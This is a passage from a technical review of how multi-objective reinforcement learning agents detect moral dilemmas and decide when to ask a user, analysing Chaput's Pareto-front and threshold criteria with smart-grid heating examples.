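(Bai and colleagues also give an approximation for large n, (log n)^(m−1)/(m−1)!, using natural logarithms. For 45 actions and four values it gives only 9.2, about half the exact figure, so it isn't suitable for a list this short.)

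*Pareto points in growing dimensions* (Ilienko and Jin, 2026) shows that, for a large number of actions n, dominance almost disappears once the number of values passes about 2.885 log n, which would be about 11 values for 45 actions. Chaput says his method could in theory handle dozens of values. With 24 independent values, the chance that any of the 45 actions dominates any other is below 1 in 8,000, so the Pareto front would almost always contain every action.

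When Chaput and colleagues tested their method, the front contained between 5 and 28 of the 45 actions, with a mean of 16. That is close to the model's prediction of 18.1, but the match may be a coincidence, because the model assumes independent scores and real scores are not independent. With only two values, the front would contain one action if the actions ranked in the same order on both, all 45 if they ranked in opposite orders, as on the heating dial, and 4.4 on average if the scores were independent.

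In the smart grid, the two values probably align for some actions and conflict for others. Buying from the national grid costs money and lowers the environmental score, so it is worse for both affordability and environmental sustainability. Selling to the national grid earns money but lowers the environmental score, so the two values conflict. The effects of alignment and conflict on the size of the front could roughly cancel out.

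Correlation between values can greatly affect the size of the front. *Pareto Local Optima of Multiobjective NK-Landscapes with Correlated Objectives* (2012) reports the average number of solutions that no neighbouring solution dominates, a local version of the front, in artificial problems with two objectives and 262,144 possible solutions. The average was 82,093 when the correlation between the objectives was −0.9, and 672 when it was +0.9. A designer therefore can't predict how often the test will report a dilemma from the number of values alone. But one action would regularly be best on every value only if the values agreed very closely, and an agent with such values would have little need for the test.

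### Ignoring small differences

The obvious repair is to ignore differences too small to matter. Optimisation researchers call this epsilon-dominance, and *Approximation Guarantees for the Non-Dominated Sorting Genetic Algorithm II (NSGA-II)* (2022) credits the idea to a 2002 paper by Laumanns and colleagues. In the additive version, x epsilon-dominates y if

xᵢ + ε ≥ yᵢ for every value i

where ε is the tolerance. There is also a multiplicative version, which *Multi-objective Influence Diagrams* (2012) uses, where (1 + ε)xᵢ has to be at least yᵢ. It is a poor fit for scores that can be 0, because multiplying 0 by any tolerance still gives 0. An action with no comfort at all would never count as close to one with a comfort score of 0.001.

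The additive version removes the first cause by treating an action as unsatisfactory only if another action beats it by more than ε on at least one value. A tolerance of 0.01 resolves Chaput's example, because (0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9) is within 0.01 of (0.900001, 0, 0, 0) on the first value and far ahead on the others. It also prevents the false alarm on the dial whose two best settings are 0.50 and 0.51.

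A tolerance does little about the second. If one specialist profile has found an action that scores (0.9, 0.3) and another has found one that scores (0.3, 0.9), each action trails the other by 0.6 on one value. A tolerance large enough to cover that gap would hide the kind of choice that the agent should refer to a person.

Allowing a tolerance does not remove the third cause either. Suppose the scores are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1. The chance that a given action comes within a tolerance ε of the best score on one value is then almost exactly 1/n + ε, so the chance that some action does so on every value is at most about n(1/n + ε)^m. For 45 actions and four values, a tolerance of 0.01 raises the chance of finding a satisfactory action from 1 in 91,000 to at most about 1 in 20,000. With a tolerance of 0.1, a tenth of the whole scale, the chance is still only about 1 in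 100, so the agent would report a dilemma in roughly 99 situations out of 100.

On the original heating dial, the best available score is 1 on each value. A setting x comes within ε of both only if x² and (1 − x)² are both at most ε, which is impossible until ε reaches 0.25. At that point setting 0.5 becomes satisfactory and the alarm stops, but the agent now ignores a loss of a quarter of the comfort scale. A tolerance this large permits substantial losses as well as filtering out noise, so somebody has to decide how far below the best available score an action may fall on each value.

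Epsilon-dominance is better suited to the job its inventors had in mind, which is to replace a large front with a shorter list. The agent can't simply delete every action that another one epsilon-dominates, since neighbouring settings on the dial epsilon-dominate each other and would all disappear. Instead, it looks for a small set in which every action on the front has a close enough substitute. With a tolerance of 0.1, three settings are enough to cover the whole dial:

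| Setting | Ecology | Comfort |
|---|---|---|
| 0.315 | 0.90 | 0.53 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.685 | 0.53 | 0.90 |

A resident could easily choose among these. *Optimising Urban Flood Resilience* (2026) says such a set "still captures the essential trade-offs among objectives". This makes the set useful for choosing, but it also means that adding a tolerance doesn't fix the test, which reports a dilemma whenever a trade-off remains. The list is also not always short. *The Cone epsilon-Dominance* (2020) gives an upper limit on its length, which for scores between 0 and 1 is (1/ε)^(m−1), where ε is the tolerance and m is the number of values. With a tolerance of 0.1, the limit is 10 options for two values but 1,000 for four, so with four values it guarantees no reduction for an agent with 45 actions.

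### What the front is still good for

Chaput stopped using the front as a test but still used it to filter actions. When the agent has to ask its user, it first removes every dominated action. The user loses nothing if the Q-values are accurate and cover everything the user cares about, because for each removed action, another is at least as good on every value. The remaining actions needn't be incommensurable, since even a trivial trade-off between two actions keeps both on the front.

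Sixteen options are still a lot to compare, so Chaput and colleagues add a second filter. If two actions on the front differ by less than 3 per cent on each of their six quantities, the agent drops one of them. The filter left between 2 and 7 options, 4 on average.

Unlike epsilon-dominance, which compares the actions' scores, the second filter compares what the actions do. Chaput chose this deliberately, arguing that the difference between consuming 590 Wh and 600 Wh is probably not worth showing to a user, but that two actions with quite different quantities are different choices even if their scores are nearly equal. A resident might care whether the heat comes from the house's own battery or from the neighbourhood's supply even if the four rewards are the same, and a filter based on scores would hide that choice.

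His filter also has a weakness, because actions with similar quantities can have different scores. For a school at full capacity, 3 per cent of one quantity is 6,150 Wh, more than twice the most that a household can move with the same kind of action. During a shortage, a difference of that size could matter a lot to the neighbours. The agent could avoid this by merging two actions only when both their quantities and their scores are close.

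## Testing whether any action is good enough on every value

An agent that compares its actions only with each other will report a dilemma whenever a trade-off remains, so Chaput's second test adds a minimum standard for each moral value, set by the user. The agent is in a dilemma if none of its actions meets all of these standards. This applies the "no acceptable option" notion of dilemma to learned Q-values.

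This test gives better answers in two cases that the Pareto front got wrong. Suppose a user requires a score of at least 0.8 on each of two values. If the agent's options score (0.9, 0.9) and (0.95, 0), the first is acceptable, so the agent takes it. If they score (0.1, 0.1) and (0.05, 0.05), neither is acceptable, so the agent asks the user, even though the first option is better on both values.

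### Measuring Q-values against a perfect record

Users can't easily set standards for raw Q-values, because these grow with training. In *Identifying and addressing dilemmas with contextualized user preferences*, Chaput gives the example of a Q-value that is 6 after 5,000 steps but would be 11 after 10,000. A user who sees only the 6 can't tell whether it is good. The agent therefore also learns a theoretical Q-value for each action, which is the Q-value it would have if every reward were the maximum. With a maximum reward of 1, the update is

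T(s, a) ← α [ 1 + γ max T(s′, a′) ] + (1 − α) T(s, a)

The agent makes this update at the same time as the ordinary one, so the two numbers grow together. The satisfaction ratio for moral value k is

ratioₖ(s, a) = Qₖ(s, a) / T(s, a)

An action with a Q-value of 6 and a theoretical Q-value of 7 has a ratio of 0.86, which Chaput considers quite good. If the Q-value is still 6 when the theoretical Q-value reaches 11, the ratio drops to 0.55.

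The ratio corrects for unequal training. In an earlier example, an action that always earned 0.8 had a Q-value of only 0.33 after five trials, while an action that always earned 0.5 had reached 0.50 after fifty. Dividing these by their theoretical Q-values, 0.41 and 0.99, gives ratios of 0.8 and 0.5, so the better action ranks higher.

But the ratio does not correct for luck. If the agent has tried an action once and happened to receive a reward of 1, the action's Q-value and theoretical Q-value are both 0.1, so the ratio is 1 and the action meets any threshold. With the raw Q-value of 0.1, the agent would at least have been cautious about the action.

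If γ is below 1 and no reward exceeds 1, Q-values can't exceed 1/(1 − γ), although Chaput describes them as unbounded. This ceiling is 10 when γ = 0.9. After long training, every theoretical Q-value is close to the ceiling, and dividing by it only changes the scale.

### Thresholds and alternatives

The user sets an ethical threshold ζₖ between 0 and 1 for each moral value k. Two definitions complete the criterion:

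- an action a is acceptable in situation s if ratioₖ(s, a) ≥ ζₖ for every value k
- a situation is a dilemma if no available action is acceptable

With thresholds of 0.8 and 0.75, an action has to earn at least 80 per cent of the theoretical maximum on one value and 75 per cent on the other. Chaput allows a different threshold for each value, partly because people care about some values more than others and partly because some may be harder for an agent to learn.

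With a single set of thresholds, a user can't say they would accept less of one value in exchange for more of another. In their 2023 paper, Chaput and colleagues therefore let the user list several sets. For example, a user might accept either 60 per cent on both ecology and well-being, or 80 per cent on ecology and 50 per cent on well-being. An action is acceptable if it meets every threshold in at least one set. On the heating dial, with comfort standing in for well-being, settings from about 0.37 to 0.63 meet the first set and settings from about 0.29 to 0.45 meet the second, so the user accepts anything from about 0.29 to 0.63.

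The agent can't combine thresholds from different sets. An action that scores 0.7 on ecology and 0.55 on well-being is unacceptable to this user, because its well-being score is too low for one set and its ecology score is too low for the other.

Alternative sets of thresholds also make it easier to overlook a value. When Chaput first suggested them in his thesis, he gave the example of a user who would accept either (0.8, 0.75, 0, 0) or (0.6, 0, 0.9, 0). He points out that a user can ignore a value in one set and still protect it in another. But in this example the fourth value has a threshold of 0 in both sets, so an action could be acceptable even if it served that value as badly as possible.

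Alternatives also don't depend on the situation, so one that a user adds for cold nights applies on mild nights too. Each added alternative can only make more actions acceptable, so it can only reduce the number of dilemmas.

### How close the decision is

Chaput's criterion gives a yes or no answer. The same criterion can be restated as a number, the margin, which he does not use himself:

margin(s) = max over actions a of { min over values k of [ ratioₖ(s, a) − ζₖ ] }

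For each action, the agent measures how far the action is above or below the threshold for each value and takes the lowest result. The margin is the highest of these results across all actions. It is negative exactly when no action is acceptable, which is when the agent faces a dilemma. If the user has listed alternatives, the agent calculates a margin for each and keeps the highest.

The heating dial involves only one decision, so its theoretical Q-values are 1 and its scores are already ratios.

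| Ecology threshold | Comfort threshold | Best setting | Margin | Dilemma? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.5 | +0.05 | No |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.5 | −0.05 | Yes |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.3 | +0.01 | No |
| 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.75 | +0.14 | No |

A margin of −0.05 means that lowering both thresholds by 0.05 would make an action acceptable. The margin doesn't show whether the thresholds conflict or whether no action can meet one of them even on its own.

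The margin also shows how large the estimation errors can be without changing the verdict. If every estimated ratio is within 0.04 of its true value, so is the margin, and a margin of +0.05 or −0.05 gives the right verdict. An error of 0.06 could reverse the verdict, as it did earlier when an agent estimated the comfort of setting 0.5 at 0.69 instead of 0.75.

Leaving out actions can lower the margin but never raise it. With thresholds of 0.7, the agent in the earlier example that tried only six settings of the dial would find a margin of −0.06, although the true margin is +0.05. If its estimates are accurate, an agent that has missed some good actions may therefore ask unnecessarily, but it will not overlook a dilemma.

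### Two versions of the criterion

In the thesis, the agent searches only the Pareto front for an acceptable action, while in the 2023 paper it searches all the proposed actions. This makes no difference if every action has the same theoretical Q-value. Any acceptable action off the front is dominated by one on it, and when the theoretical Q-values are equal, the dominating action's ratios are at least as high, so it is acceptable too.

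The versions can disagree when theoretical Q-values differ. Suppose the user demands 0.8 on both values and the agent has two actions:

| Action | Q-values | Theoretical Q-value | Ratios |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (6, 6) | 7 | (0.86, 0.86) |
| B | (7, 7) | 11 | (0.64, 0.64) |

B dominates A on Q-values, so only B is on the front. B misses both thresholds, so an agent following the thesis reports a dilemma. An agent following the 2023 paper also checks A, finds it acceptable and takes it.

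The 2023 version is better here. A's theoretical Q-value is lower because the agent has tried A less often, or because A leads to situations the agent has rarely visited, so the lower value is not evidence of how well A serves either value the agent is meant to respect. But the 2023 version still uses the front to shorten the list of options it shows the user. If the user demanded 0.9, neither action would be acceptable, and the agent would offer only B. Calculating the front from ratios instead of Q-values would solve the problem in both versions.

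### Choosing among acceptable actions

If several actions are acceptable, Chaput has the agent take the one with the largest sum of Q-values. This is a weighted sum with equal weights, so the agent returns to scalarisation for every decision it makes alone. With thresholds of 0.5 and equal theoretical Q-values, it would prefer an action with ratios of (0.95, 0.52) to one with (0.7, 0.7), even though the user never said that a large gain on one value was worth leaving the other barely above its threshold.

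Equal weights can also work against the priorities a user has tried to express. A resident who cares mostly about comfort might set thresholds of 0.9 for comfort and 0.4 for ecology, which makes settings from about 0.68 to 0.77 acceptable. The sum of the two scores is highest at 0.5 and falls on either side, so the agent chooses 0.68, the acceptable setting with the least comfort.

In the last chapter of his thesis, *Synthesis, discussion, and perspectives*, Chaput criticises weight-based preferences because they assume that moral values are commensurable, meaning that people can trade one against another at some numerical rate. The sum rule makes the same assumption. Thresholds limit this problem, because the agent can trade values only within the range the user has accepted.

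An agent could instead choose the action with the largest margin. It would then prefer (0.7, 0.7) to (0.95, 0.52), and the resident would get setting 0.75, with a comfort score of 0.94. This rule isn't neutral either, since it treats a hundredth above the comfort threshold as equal to a hundredth above the ecology threshold. An agent could also ask the user for a general rule to apply above the thresholds, such as "favour comfort", which would take only one extra question.

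### Rewards below zero

The ratio runs from 0 to 1 only if rewards are never negative. The rewards in the smart grid meet this condition, but designers often use penalties. If an agent receives 0 for complying with a norm and −10 for breaking it, the maximum reward is 0. The theoretical Q-value is then also 0, so calculating the ratio requires dividing by zero.

When even the best possible reward is negative, worse actions get higher ratios. Suppose the reward for ecology is minus the emissions of an action, and the cleanest possible action scores −1. In a single decision, an action that emits four times as much has a ratio of −4/−1 = 4, which meets every threshold.

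Designers can avoid both problems by rescaling each reward to run from 0 to 1 before the agent starts learning:

rescaled reward = (reward − worst) / (best − worst)

A reward's score on a scale from 0 to 1 depends on what the designer counts as the worst case. If rewards run from −10 to 0, a reward of −1 becomes 0.9. If the designer adds a disaster worth −100, the same −1 becomes 0.99, and a threshold of 0.95 no longer excludes it. A user who sets a threshold of 80 per cent therefore needs to know which outcome counts as 0 per cent.

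### A grave wrong followed by good conduct

Even with well-scaled rewards, the ratio can hide a serious violation. Once the agent is fully trained, the ratio is a weighted average of present and future rewards, with a weight of only 1 − γ on the present reward. With γ = 0.9, an action that violates a value completely now but leads to perfect conduct afterwards has a Q-value of 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9. The theoretical Q-value is 10, so the ratio is 0.9, and a user who requires only 0.8 will not be told about the violation.

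Two complete violations in a row give a ratio of 0.81. With γ = 0.99, the ratio would stay above 0.8 through 22 such violations in a row, which is almost a full day in a simulation with hourly steps.

The good conduct may never arrive, either. Each Q-value assumes that the agent will later follow the weights of an exploration profile, but a deployed agent takes the acceptable action with the largest sum. Suppose it faces the same choice between a careful and a harmful action at every step, with γ = 0.9. The profile that specialises in ecology assumes that the agent will always be careful later, and arrives at these estimates:

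| Action | Rewards now for ecology, comfort, affordability | Ratios | Sum of Q-values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | (1, 0.4, 0.4) | (1, 0.4, 0.4) | 18 |
| Harmful | (0, 1, 1) | (0.9, 0.46, 0.46) | 18.2 |

On these figures, both actions would be acceptable to a user who demands 0.8 on ecology and 0.4 on the other values. The agent takes the harmful one because its sum is larger, and it repeats the same calculation and choice at each later step. Its actual ecology score is 0 at every step, while the estimated ratio stays at 0.9. The estimates from the generalist and the other specialists don't prevent the repeated harm, because they assume harmful conduct later and so make neither action acceptable.

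Raising the ecology threshold above 0.9 would exclude the harmful action, but also an action that scored a steady 0.85 and involved no serious wrong. No single threshold on the ratio can separate steady, moderate performance from a serious wrong followed by good behaviour.

Q-values also average over random outcomes. Deschamps, Chaput and Matignon, in *Multi-objective reinforcement learning*, describe a delivery company that needs to keep two large clients. If its truck serves one client, chosen at random, on each run, both do equally well on average, but each run leaves one of them with nothing, and that client could end the contract. Similarly, an action that yields (1, 0) half the time and (0, 1) the other half has average scores of (0.5, 0.5). It meets a threshold of 0.5 on both values, even though every outcome scores 0 on one of them.

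### Adding hard prohibitions

The simplest remedy is to check the immediate reward separately. Before comparing any ratios, the agent would discard every action whose expected immediate reward is below a fixed minimum for at least one value. A minimum of 0.2 for ecology would rule out the harmful action above at every step and keep the careful one. If no action met every minimum, that would also count as a dilemma.

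This would fill a gap that Chaput and his co-authors have noticed. Deschamps and colleagues list four properties that ethical agents should have: attention to the user, adaptability, compliance with norms, and the ability to take other agents into account. They credit Chaput's method with only the first. They also argue that some applications need guarantees, such as that a self-driving car will always follow the local traffic rules.

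A floor on the present reward still misses delayed harm. An agent that drains its battery in the afternoon may not fall below the floor until the house goes cold at night. To cover such cases, the test would have to count violations over a whole period and not let good hours offset bad ones.

Singh, Ghasemi and Crowley (2026), in *Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions*, tested a version of this idea in Craftax, a survival game. They use "dilemma" for cases where an unethical action earns more points, which is closer to temptation. In one case, killing a harmless creature such as a cow is a violation, and the agent could farm instead. An agent without ethical training killed at least one such creature in 95 per cent of episodes (complete games).

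Their main method gives the agent a budget of violations per episode. The utility of an episode with game score R and v violations is

u = σ(12 (k + 0.5 − v)) × R − v

where k is the budget and σ is a function that rises steeply from 0 to 1 as its input passes 0. With a budget of one, an episode with a score of 35 and one violation is worth about 33.9. With two violations it is worth about −1.9, because the agent loses nearly all credit for its score. Singh and colleagues compared this with two objectives that work on averages:

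| Training objective | Mean game score | Episodes with more than one violation | Mean violations in the worst tenth of episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget of one violation per episode | 34.2 | 0.4% | 1.04 |
| Average of at most 0.5 violations | 34.3 | 1.3% | 1.14 |
| Weighted sum of score and penalty | 35.3 | 13.8% | 2.20 |

The difference was larger in a task that limited how much wood the agent could take. The agent with a budget committed more than one violation in 10 per cent of episodes, compared with 55 per cent for an agent with a limit on the average. The evidence comes from only one game, with three training runs per setting, and one of the wood-task runs collapsed.

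Singh and colleagues consider an average the right measure when a good period makes up for a bad one, as with a power budget. This distinction would be useful in the smart grid. Buying a lot of polluting energy in one hour and little in the next may be no worse than buying a moderate amount in both, so a ratio suits ecology fairly well. But a warm house the next day doesn't undo the harm of leaving a sick resident without heat for a night.

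The agent still occasionally exceeded the budget built into its training objective, and the method doesn't specify when it should ask a person. Blocking forbidden actions outright is stricter but causes problems when outcomes are uncertain. Kolker and colleagues show how to represent an absolute rule under which any chance of breaking the law counts as a violation. Almost everything a car does carries some chance of injuring someone, so under a similar rule against injury it could never move. A workable prohibition therefore still needs a threshold for how much risk is too much.

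### Letting users set the standard

Chaput lets users set the thresholds because he regards people as the source of ethics in the system. He explains in *Synthesis, discussion, and perspectives* that low thresholds let the agent act with full autonomy, high ones make it rely on the user every time, and those in between give it partial autonomy.

Chaput also thinks thresholds are safer than weights when users set them wrongly. Wrong weights lead to unwanted actions without any warning. If thresholds are too high, the agent asks too often, which is a nuisance but doesn't go against the user's wishes. If they are too low, the agent settles some dilemmas by the sum rule and the user never finds out. He therefore recommends erring on the high side.

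That advice assumes that the user is available and pays attention. Chaput acknowledges that nobody wants to get up at three in the morning to settle a dilemma, and suggests that the agent could then act at random or take the action with the highest average. An agent with very high thresholds would often fall back on one of these rules, which the high thresholds were meant to prevent. People who have to answer hundreds of questions may also stop reading them carefully. The best threshold depends on how bad an unnecessary question is compared with a wrong decision. If an unnecessary question wastes a minute and a wrong decision is as bad as losing an hour, asking is worthwhile when the agent has more than a 1 in 60 chance of deciding wrongly.

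The main objection to user-set thresholds is that users can make dilemmas disappear by lowering them. Suppose that during an energy shortage, the best action available to a household's agent scores 0.3 on equity. With an equity threshold of 0.7, the agent reports a dilemma. If the user lowers the threshold to 0.2, the agent takes the energy without asking the user, although the effect on the neighbours is the same. Chaput and colleagues allow users to set every threshold to 0, which rules out dilemmas.

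Residents can reasonably decide how much discomfort they will accept themselves. But the equity threshold protects other people, and the user who sets it gains from lowering it. The community or a regulator could set minimum thresholds for such values and let users choose higher ones.

Users also need to know roughly what the agent can achieve. Chaput's agents scored much lower on environmental sustainability than on the other values, so someone who set the same high threshold for every value would constantly have to settle dilemmas. Showing users the typical ratios would help them choose thresholds, but Chaput warns that it could lead them to "reduce the desirable to the automatable" by accepting whatever the machine can manage. He suggests that an agent might instead learn the thresholds from how people settle dilemmas. This could have the same effect, because a person who picks the least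 bad option in a shortage may not think it is good enough.

Dargasz's more basic concern is that an agent with a threshold treats a moral goal as something it need only fulfil "well enough". She calls the threshold an "ethical hyper-parameter", a technical setting that is also a moral choice, and thinks designers must be able to leave it out. Chaput's criterion gives them no good way to do so. A threshold of 0 ignores the value, and a threshold of 1 requires a perfect record, which would make nearly every situation a dilemma. A user can't use a threshold to tell the agent to do as much as it can for a value.

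### Satisficing, aspirations and acceptable risk

Researchers in other fields also use standards of "good enough", but mostly to choose an action. The economist Herbert Simon introduced the term "satisficing" in the 1950s for taking an option that meets one's standards instead of searching for the best one. Chaput's agent satisfices when deciding whether to ask its user, but goes back to maximising once it has found acceptable actions.

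*Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (2024) gives the agent an aspiration, which is a range for the expected result when there is only one criterion. If the range doesn't fit what an action can lead to, the agent shifts it, and narrows it if necessary. For example, if the aspiration is 4 to 6 and an action can lead to anything from 5 to 9, the aspiration for that action becomes 5 to 7. Chaput's agent would keep the original standard and report a dilemma if no action met it. An agent that adjusts its aspirations can always continue, but it doesn't alert anyone when the original aspiration couldn't be met. Unlike a threshold, an aspiration sets a maximum as well as a minimum.

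The closest parallel comes from self-driving cars. *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (2022) introduces a maximum acceptable risk. The car sorts its possible paths into levels of validity and must choose from the highest level that contains any. It can take a path that exceeds this maximum only if it has no other option. For example, if overtaking a cyclist would be too risky, the car stays behind, because that is a valid alternative.

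Both the car and Chaput's agent check whether any option meets a fixed standard. When none does, the car, unlike Chaput's agent, has to take the best remaining path because it has no time to ask its passengers before a crash. The paper also differs from Chaput's work on who should set the standard, treating the acceptable level of risk as a matter for society as a whole. Authorities already limit risk indirectly through speed limits and rules on safe distances. Leaving this level to society makes sense for a risk that falls on everyone on the road, and it supports setting a common minimum for equity in the smart grid.

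A limit on overall risk also can't show which moral principles conflict. *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (2026) describes a planner that minimises risk according to four ethical principles, and reports the criticism that some of them directly oppose each other in certain scenarios. A planner with a separate threshold for each principle could at least detect these conflicts.

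No published work from 2024 to October 2026 appears to extend Chaput's criterion directly. The review by Deschamps and colleagues, two of whom helped develop the criterion, doesn't mention a successor. The closest work is by Kolker and colleagues, whose agent also looks for an acceptable policy and treats the lack of one as a dilemma. However, their agent needs a finite list of situations and has no thresholds for users to set. Ghasemi and Crowley suggest using minimum thresholds to select among whole policies. An agent that met these thresholds overall could still fall short of them in a particular situation, so it would need a further test to determine when to ask the user.

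## Telling a conflict between values from a value that cannot be met

A user who learns that no action is acceptable still doesn't know why. Suikkanen, in *Consequentializing Moral Dilemmas*, describes a man who has promised to phone his wife at exactly 5 p.m. and has forgetfully promised to phone a friend at the same time. He can keep either promise but not both. Now suppose his phone is dead. He will break both promises, but not because they conflict. Or suppose the phone works and has a button for three-way calls that he has never noticed. He could then keep both promises, so he only believes he is in a dilemma.

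An agent with thresholds can fail to find an acceptable action for three reasons. In a joint conflict, the agent can reach each threshold separately, but no single action reaches them all. In a shortfall, at least one threshold is out of reach even if the agent ignores the other values. In the third case, an acceptable action exists but the agent hasn't found it. Only a joint conflict fits the standard philosophical definition of a moral dilemma, in which the agent can meet each requirement but not all of them. Chaput's criterion gives the same answer in all three cases, although he warns users in *Identifying and addressing dilemmas with contextualized user preferences* that the system may fail because it learned imperfectly or because the situation makes success impossible.

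### A two-part test

Two checks separate a joint conflict from a shortfall. No published work appears to state them for learned Q-values, so they are a proposal, which expresses two clauses of the standard definition in terms of Chaput's thresholds. A situation s is a joint conflict if

1. for each moral value k, some available action a has ratioₖ(s, a) ≥ ζₖ
2. no available action has ratioₖ(s, a) ≥ ζₖ for every value k at once

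If the first part fails, the situation is a shortfall. The second part then holds, since no action can reach every threshold if one of them is out of reach.

On the heating dial, thresholds of 0.8 produce a joint conflict because the agent can reach either one alone but not both. With a weaker heater, whose comfort score is 0.6 × (1 − (1 − x)²), even full power gives only 0.6, so a comfort threshold of 0.7 produces a shortfall.

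| Heater | Thresholds for ecology and comfort | Highest ecology | Highest comfort | Margin | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.7 and 0.7 | 1 | 1 | +0.05 | Acceptable action |
| Ordinary | 0.8 and 0.8 | 1 | 1 | −0.05 | Joint conflict |
| Weak | 0.7 and 0.7 | 1 | 0.6 | −0.16 | Shortfall on comfort |
| Weak | 0.7 and 0.5 | 1 | 0.6 | −0.02 | Joint conflict |

The margin is negative both when values conflict and when a value cannot be met, so the agent also needs the highest ratio it can reach on each value separately. In the smart grid, the profile that specialises in a value is a natural source for that figure, because its estimates assume that the agent will keep favouring that value.

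However, the highest of many noisy estimates tends to be too high. Suppose all 45 actions have a true comfort ratio of 0.6, and the agent's errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.05. The highest estimate will be about 0.71 on average. With a comfort threshold of 0.7, the agent would often conclude that it could meet the threshold and report a joint conflict. The user might then give up some ecology without getting the extra warmth.

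The first part of the test also considers only one value, so an agent could count a comfort threshold as reachable because it could take all of its neighbours' energy. A designer may want to exclude such actions from the start. *Option Ranges*, a philosophical paper on the sets of options that agents have and consider, suggests that even considering some options can be a mark of bad character. But excluding actions can change the result. If a regulator forbids settings above 0.5 on the ordinary dial, comfort can't exceed 0.75, and thresholds of 0.8 now produce a shortfall. The resident's house and wishes haven't changed, but ecology now limits what the agent may do instead of being weighed against comfort. Before applying the test, designers therefore have to decide which limits are fixed.

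### Acceptable actions the agent has not found

In the earlier example of an agent with thresholds of 0.7, the acceptable settings on the ordinary dial run from 0.452 to 0.548. If the agent tries too few settings, it can miss that range and report a false dilemma.

The two-part test doesn't catch this mistake. Suppose the agent's list contains only the settings 0, 0.4, 0.6 and 1. Setting 0.4 scores 0.84 on ecology and 0.6 scores 0.84 on comfort, so each threshold can be met separately. No setting on the list meets both, so the agent reports a joint conflict. The resident would then have to choose between a house that is slightly too cold and one that is slightly too polluting, even though setting the dial to 0.5 would meet both thresholds.

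*Option Ranges* distinguishes the options an agent actually has from those it believes it has or considers. An agent usually has too many options to think through, so it isn't at fault for considering only some of them. But the clause "no action reaches them all" refers to the options the agent actually has. If the agent has merely overlooked an acceptable action, its problem is closer to what Sayre-McCord calls an epistemic dilemma than to a genuine dilemma.

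A short list of actions can therefore create a dilemma that disappears when the agent can choose freely from a range, which is a reason to be careful with stories that offer only two options. The man with two calls to make can't keep both promises if the only possible actions are "call his wife", "call the friend" and "call neither". Sophie really can't save half of each child, but an agent can usually supply a house with an intermediate amount of heat.

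The right amount may still be hard to find. The acceptable range on the dial is 0.095 wide at thresholds of 0.7, 0.02 wide at 0.74, and a single point at 0.75. The agent is therefore most likely to report a false dilemma when the user's demands are only just achievable.

If the agent's estimates are right, finding one action that meets a threshold shows that the threshold is reachable. But a sample of actions can't by itself show that a threshold is out of reach or that several thresholds can't be met together, so "no acceptable action found" is often a more accurate message than "no acceptable action exists".

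### Finding the values that clash

With more than two values, the user will also want to know which of them conflict. Comparing them in pairs isn't enough. Suppose a house has three ways to get through a cold evening:

| Action | Comfort | Affordability | Ecology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burn gas | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Buy clean electricity | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Leave the heating off | 0 | 1 | 1 |

If the user sets any threshold above 0 for each of comfort, ecology and affordability, the agent can satisfy any two of these values but never all three. Clean electricity provides both comfort and ecology, so it would be wrong to report that those two conflict. The conflict exists only because the user also wants the heating to be affordable.

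The agent should look for minimal clashing sets. A minimal clashing set is a set of values whose thresholds the agent can't all reach, although it could reach the rest if the user gave up any one of them. In the table, the only minimal clashing set contains all three values. A shortfall is a minimal clashing set with one member, and a situation is a joint conflict when every minimal clashing set has at least two members.

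A simple way to find one of these sets is to start with all the values and leave out one at a time. If the agent still can't meet the remaining thresholds together, it discards the omitted value for good, because the conflict doesn't depend on it. Otherwise, it puts the value back. Once the agent has tried each value, those that remain form a minimal clashing set. Suppose the house in the table also had to keep noise down, and all three actions were quiet. The agent would discard noise, because leaving it out wouldn't resolve the conflict, and keep the other three values, because leaving out any one of them would.

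This procedure takes one check per value but finds only one set, and which set it finds can depend on the order in which the agent tries the values. An agent with four values can check all 15 combinations against its list of 45 actions, but an agent with 24 values would have nearly 17 million combinations to check.

Finding these minimal clashing sets complements the minimal repairs of Grandi and colleagues, whose robot drops as few values as possible. To resolve a conflict, a user has to relax at least one threshold in every such set. If comfort clashes with ecology and, separately, with affordability, relaxing comfort might resolve both clashes, while a user who keeps comfort would have to relax both ecology and affordability.

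### When the conflict comes down to a pair

On a single dial, the agent usually needs to compare only pairs. The reason is Helly's theorem, a century-old result in geometry about convex sets. A set is convex if it contains the straight line between any two of its points. A disc is convex, for example, but a crescent is not. On a line, the convex sets are the unbroken intervals. Amenta, De Loera and Soberón (2015), in *Helly's Theorem*, give the original statement: for a finite family of convex sets in d dimensions, if every d + 1 or fewer of them have a point in common, then they all do.

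Each moral value has a set of actions that reach its threshold. The agent has an acceptable action exactly when some action belongs to all of these sets. With one dial (d = 1), if the sets are intervals and every two of them share an action, then all of them share one. So if the values conflict jointly, at least two of them conflict as a pair.

The proof for a single dial is short. Each interval has a lower and an upper end. Find the value with the highest lower end and the value with the lowest upper end. If the highest lower end is above the lowest upper end, those two intervals don't meet, so their values conflict. Otherwise every setting between the two ends lies in every interval. Suppose a resident demands 0.8 on ecology, 0.8 on comfort and 0.3 on affordability, which we can score as 1 − x:

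| Value | Lowest acceptable setting | Highest acceptable setting |
|---|---|---|
| Ecology | 0 | 0.447 |
| Comfort | 0.553 | 1 |
| Affordability | 0 | 0.7 |

Comfort has the highest lower end, 0.553, and ecology has the lowest upper end, 0.447. Comfort's lower end is above ecology's upper end, so these two values conflict. Affordability is not part of the conflict.

The theorem doesn't apply to the gas and electricity example because the acceptable sets there aren't all intervals. However the designer arranges the three actions along a line, one value's acceptable set will contain both ends but not the middle. The same can happen on a real dial if, for example, a fan is quiet at low and high speeds but rattles in between.

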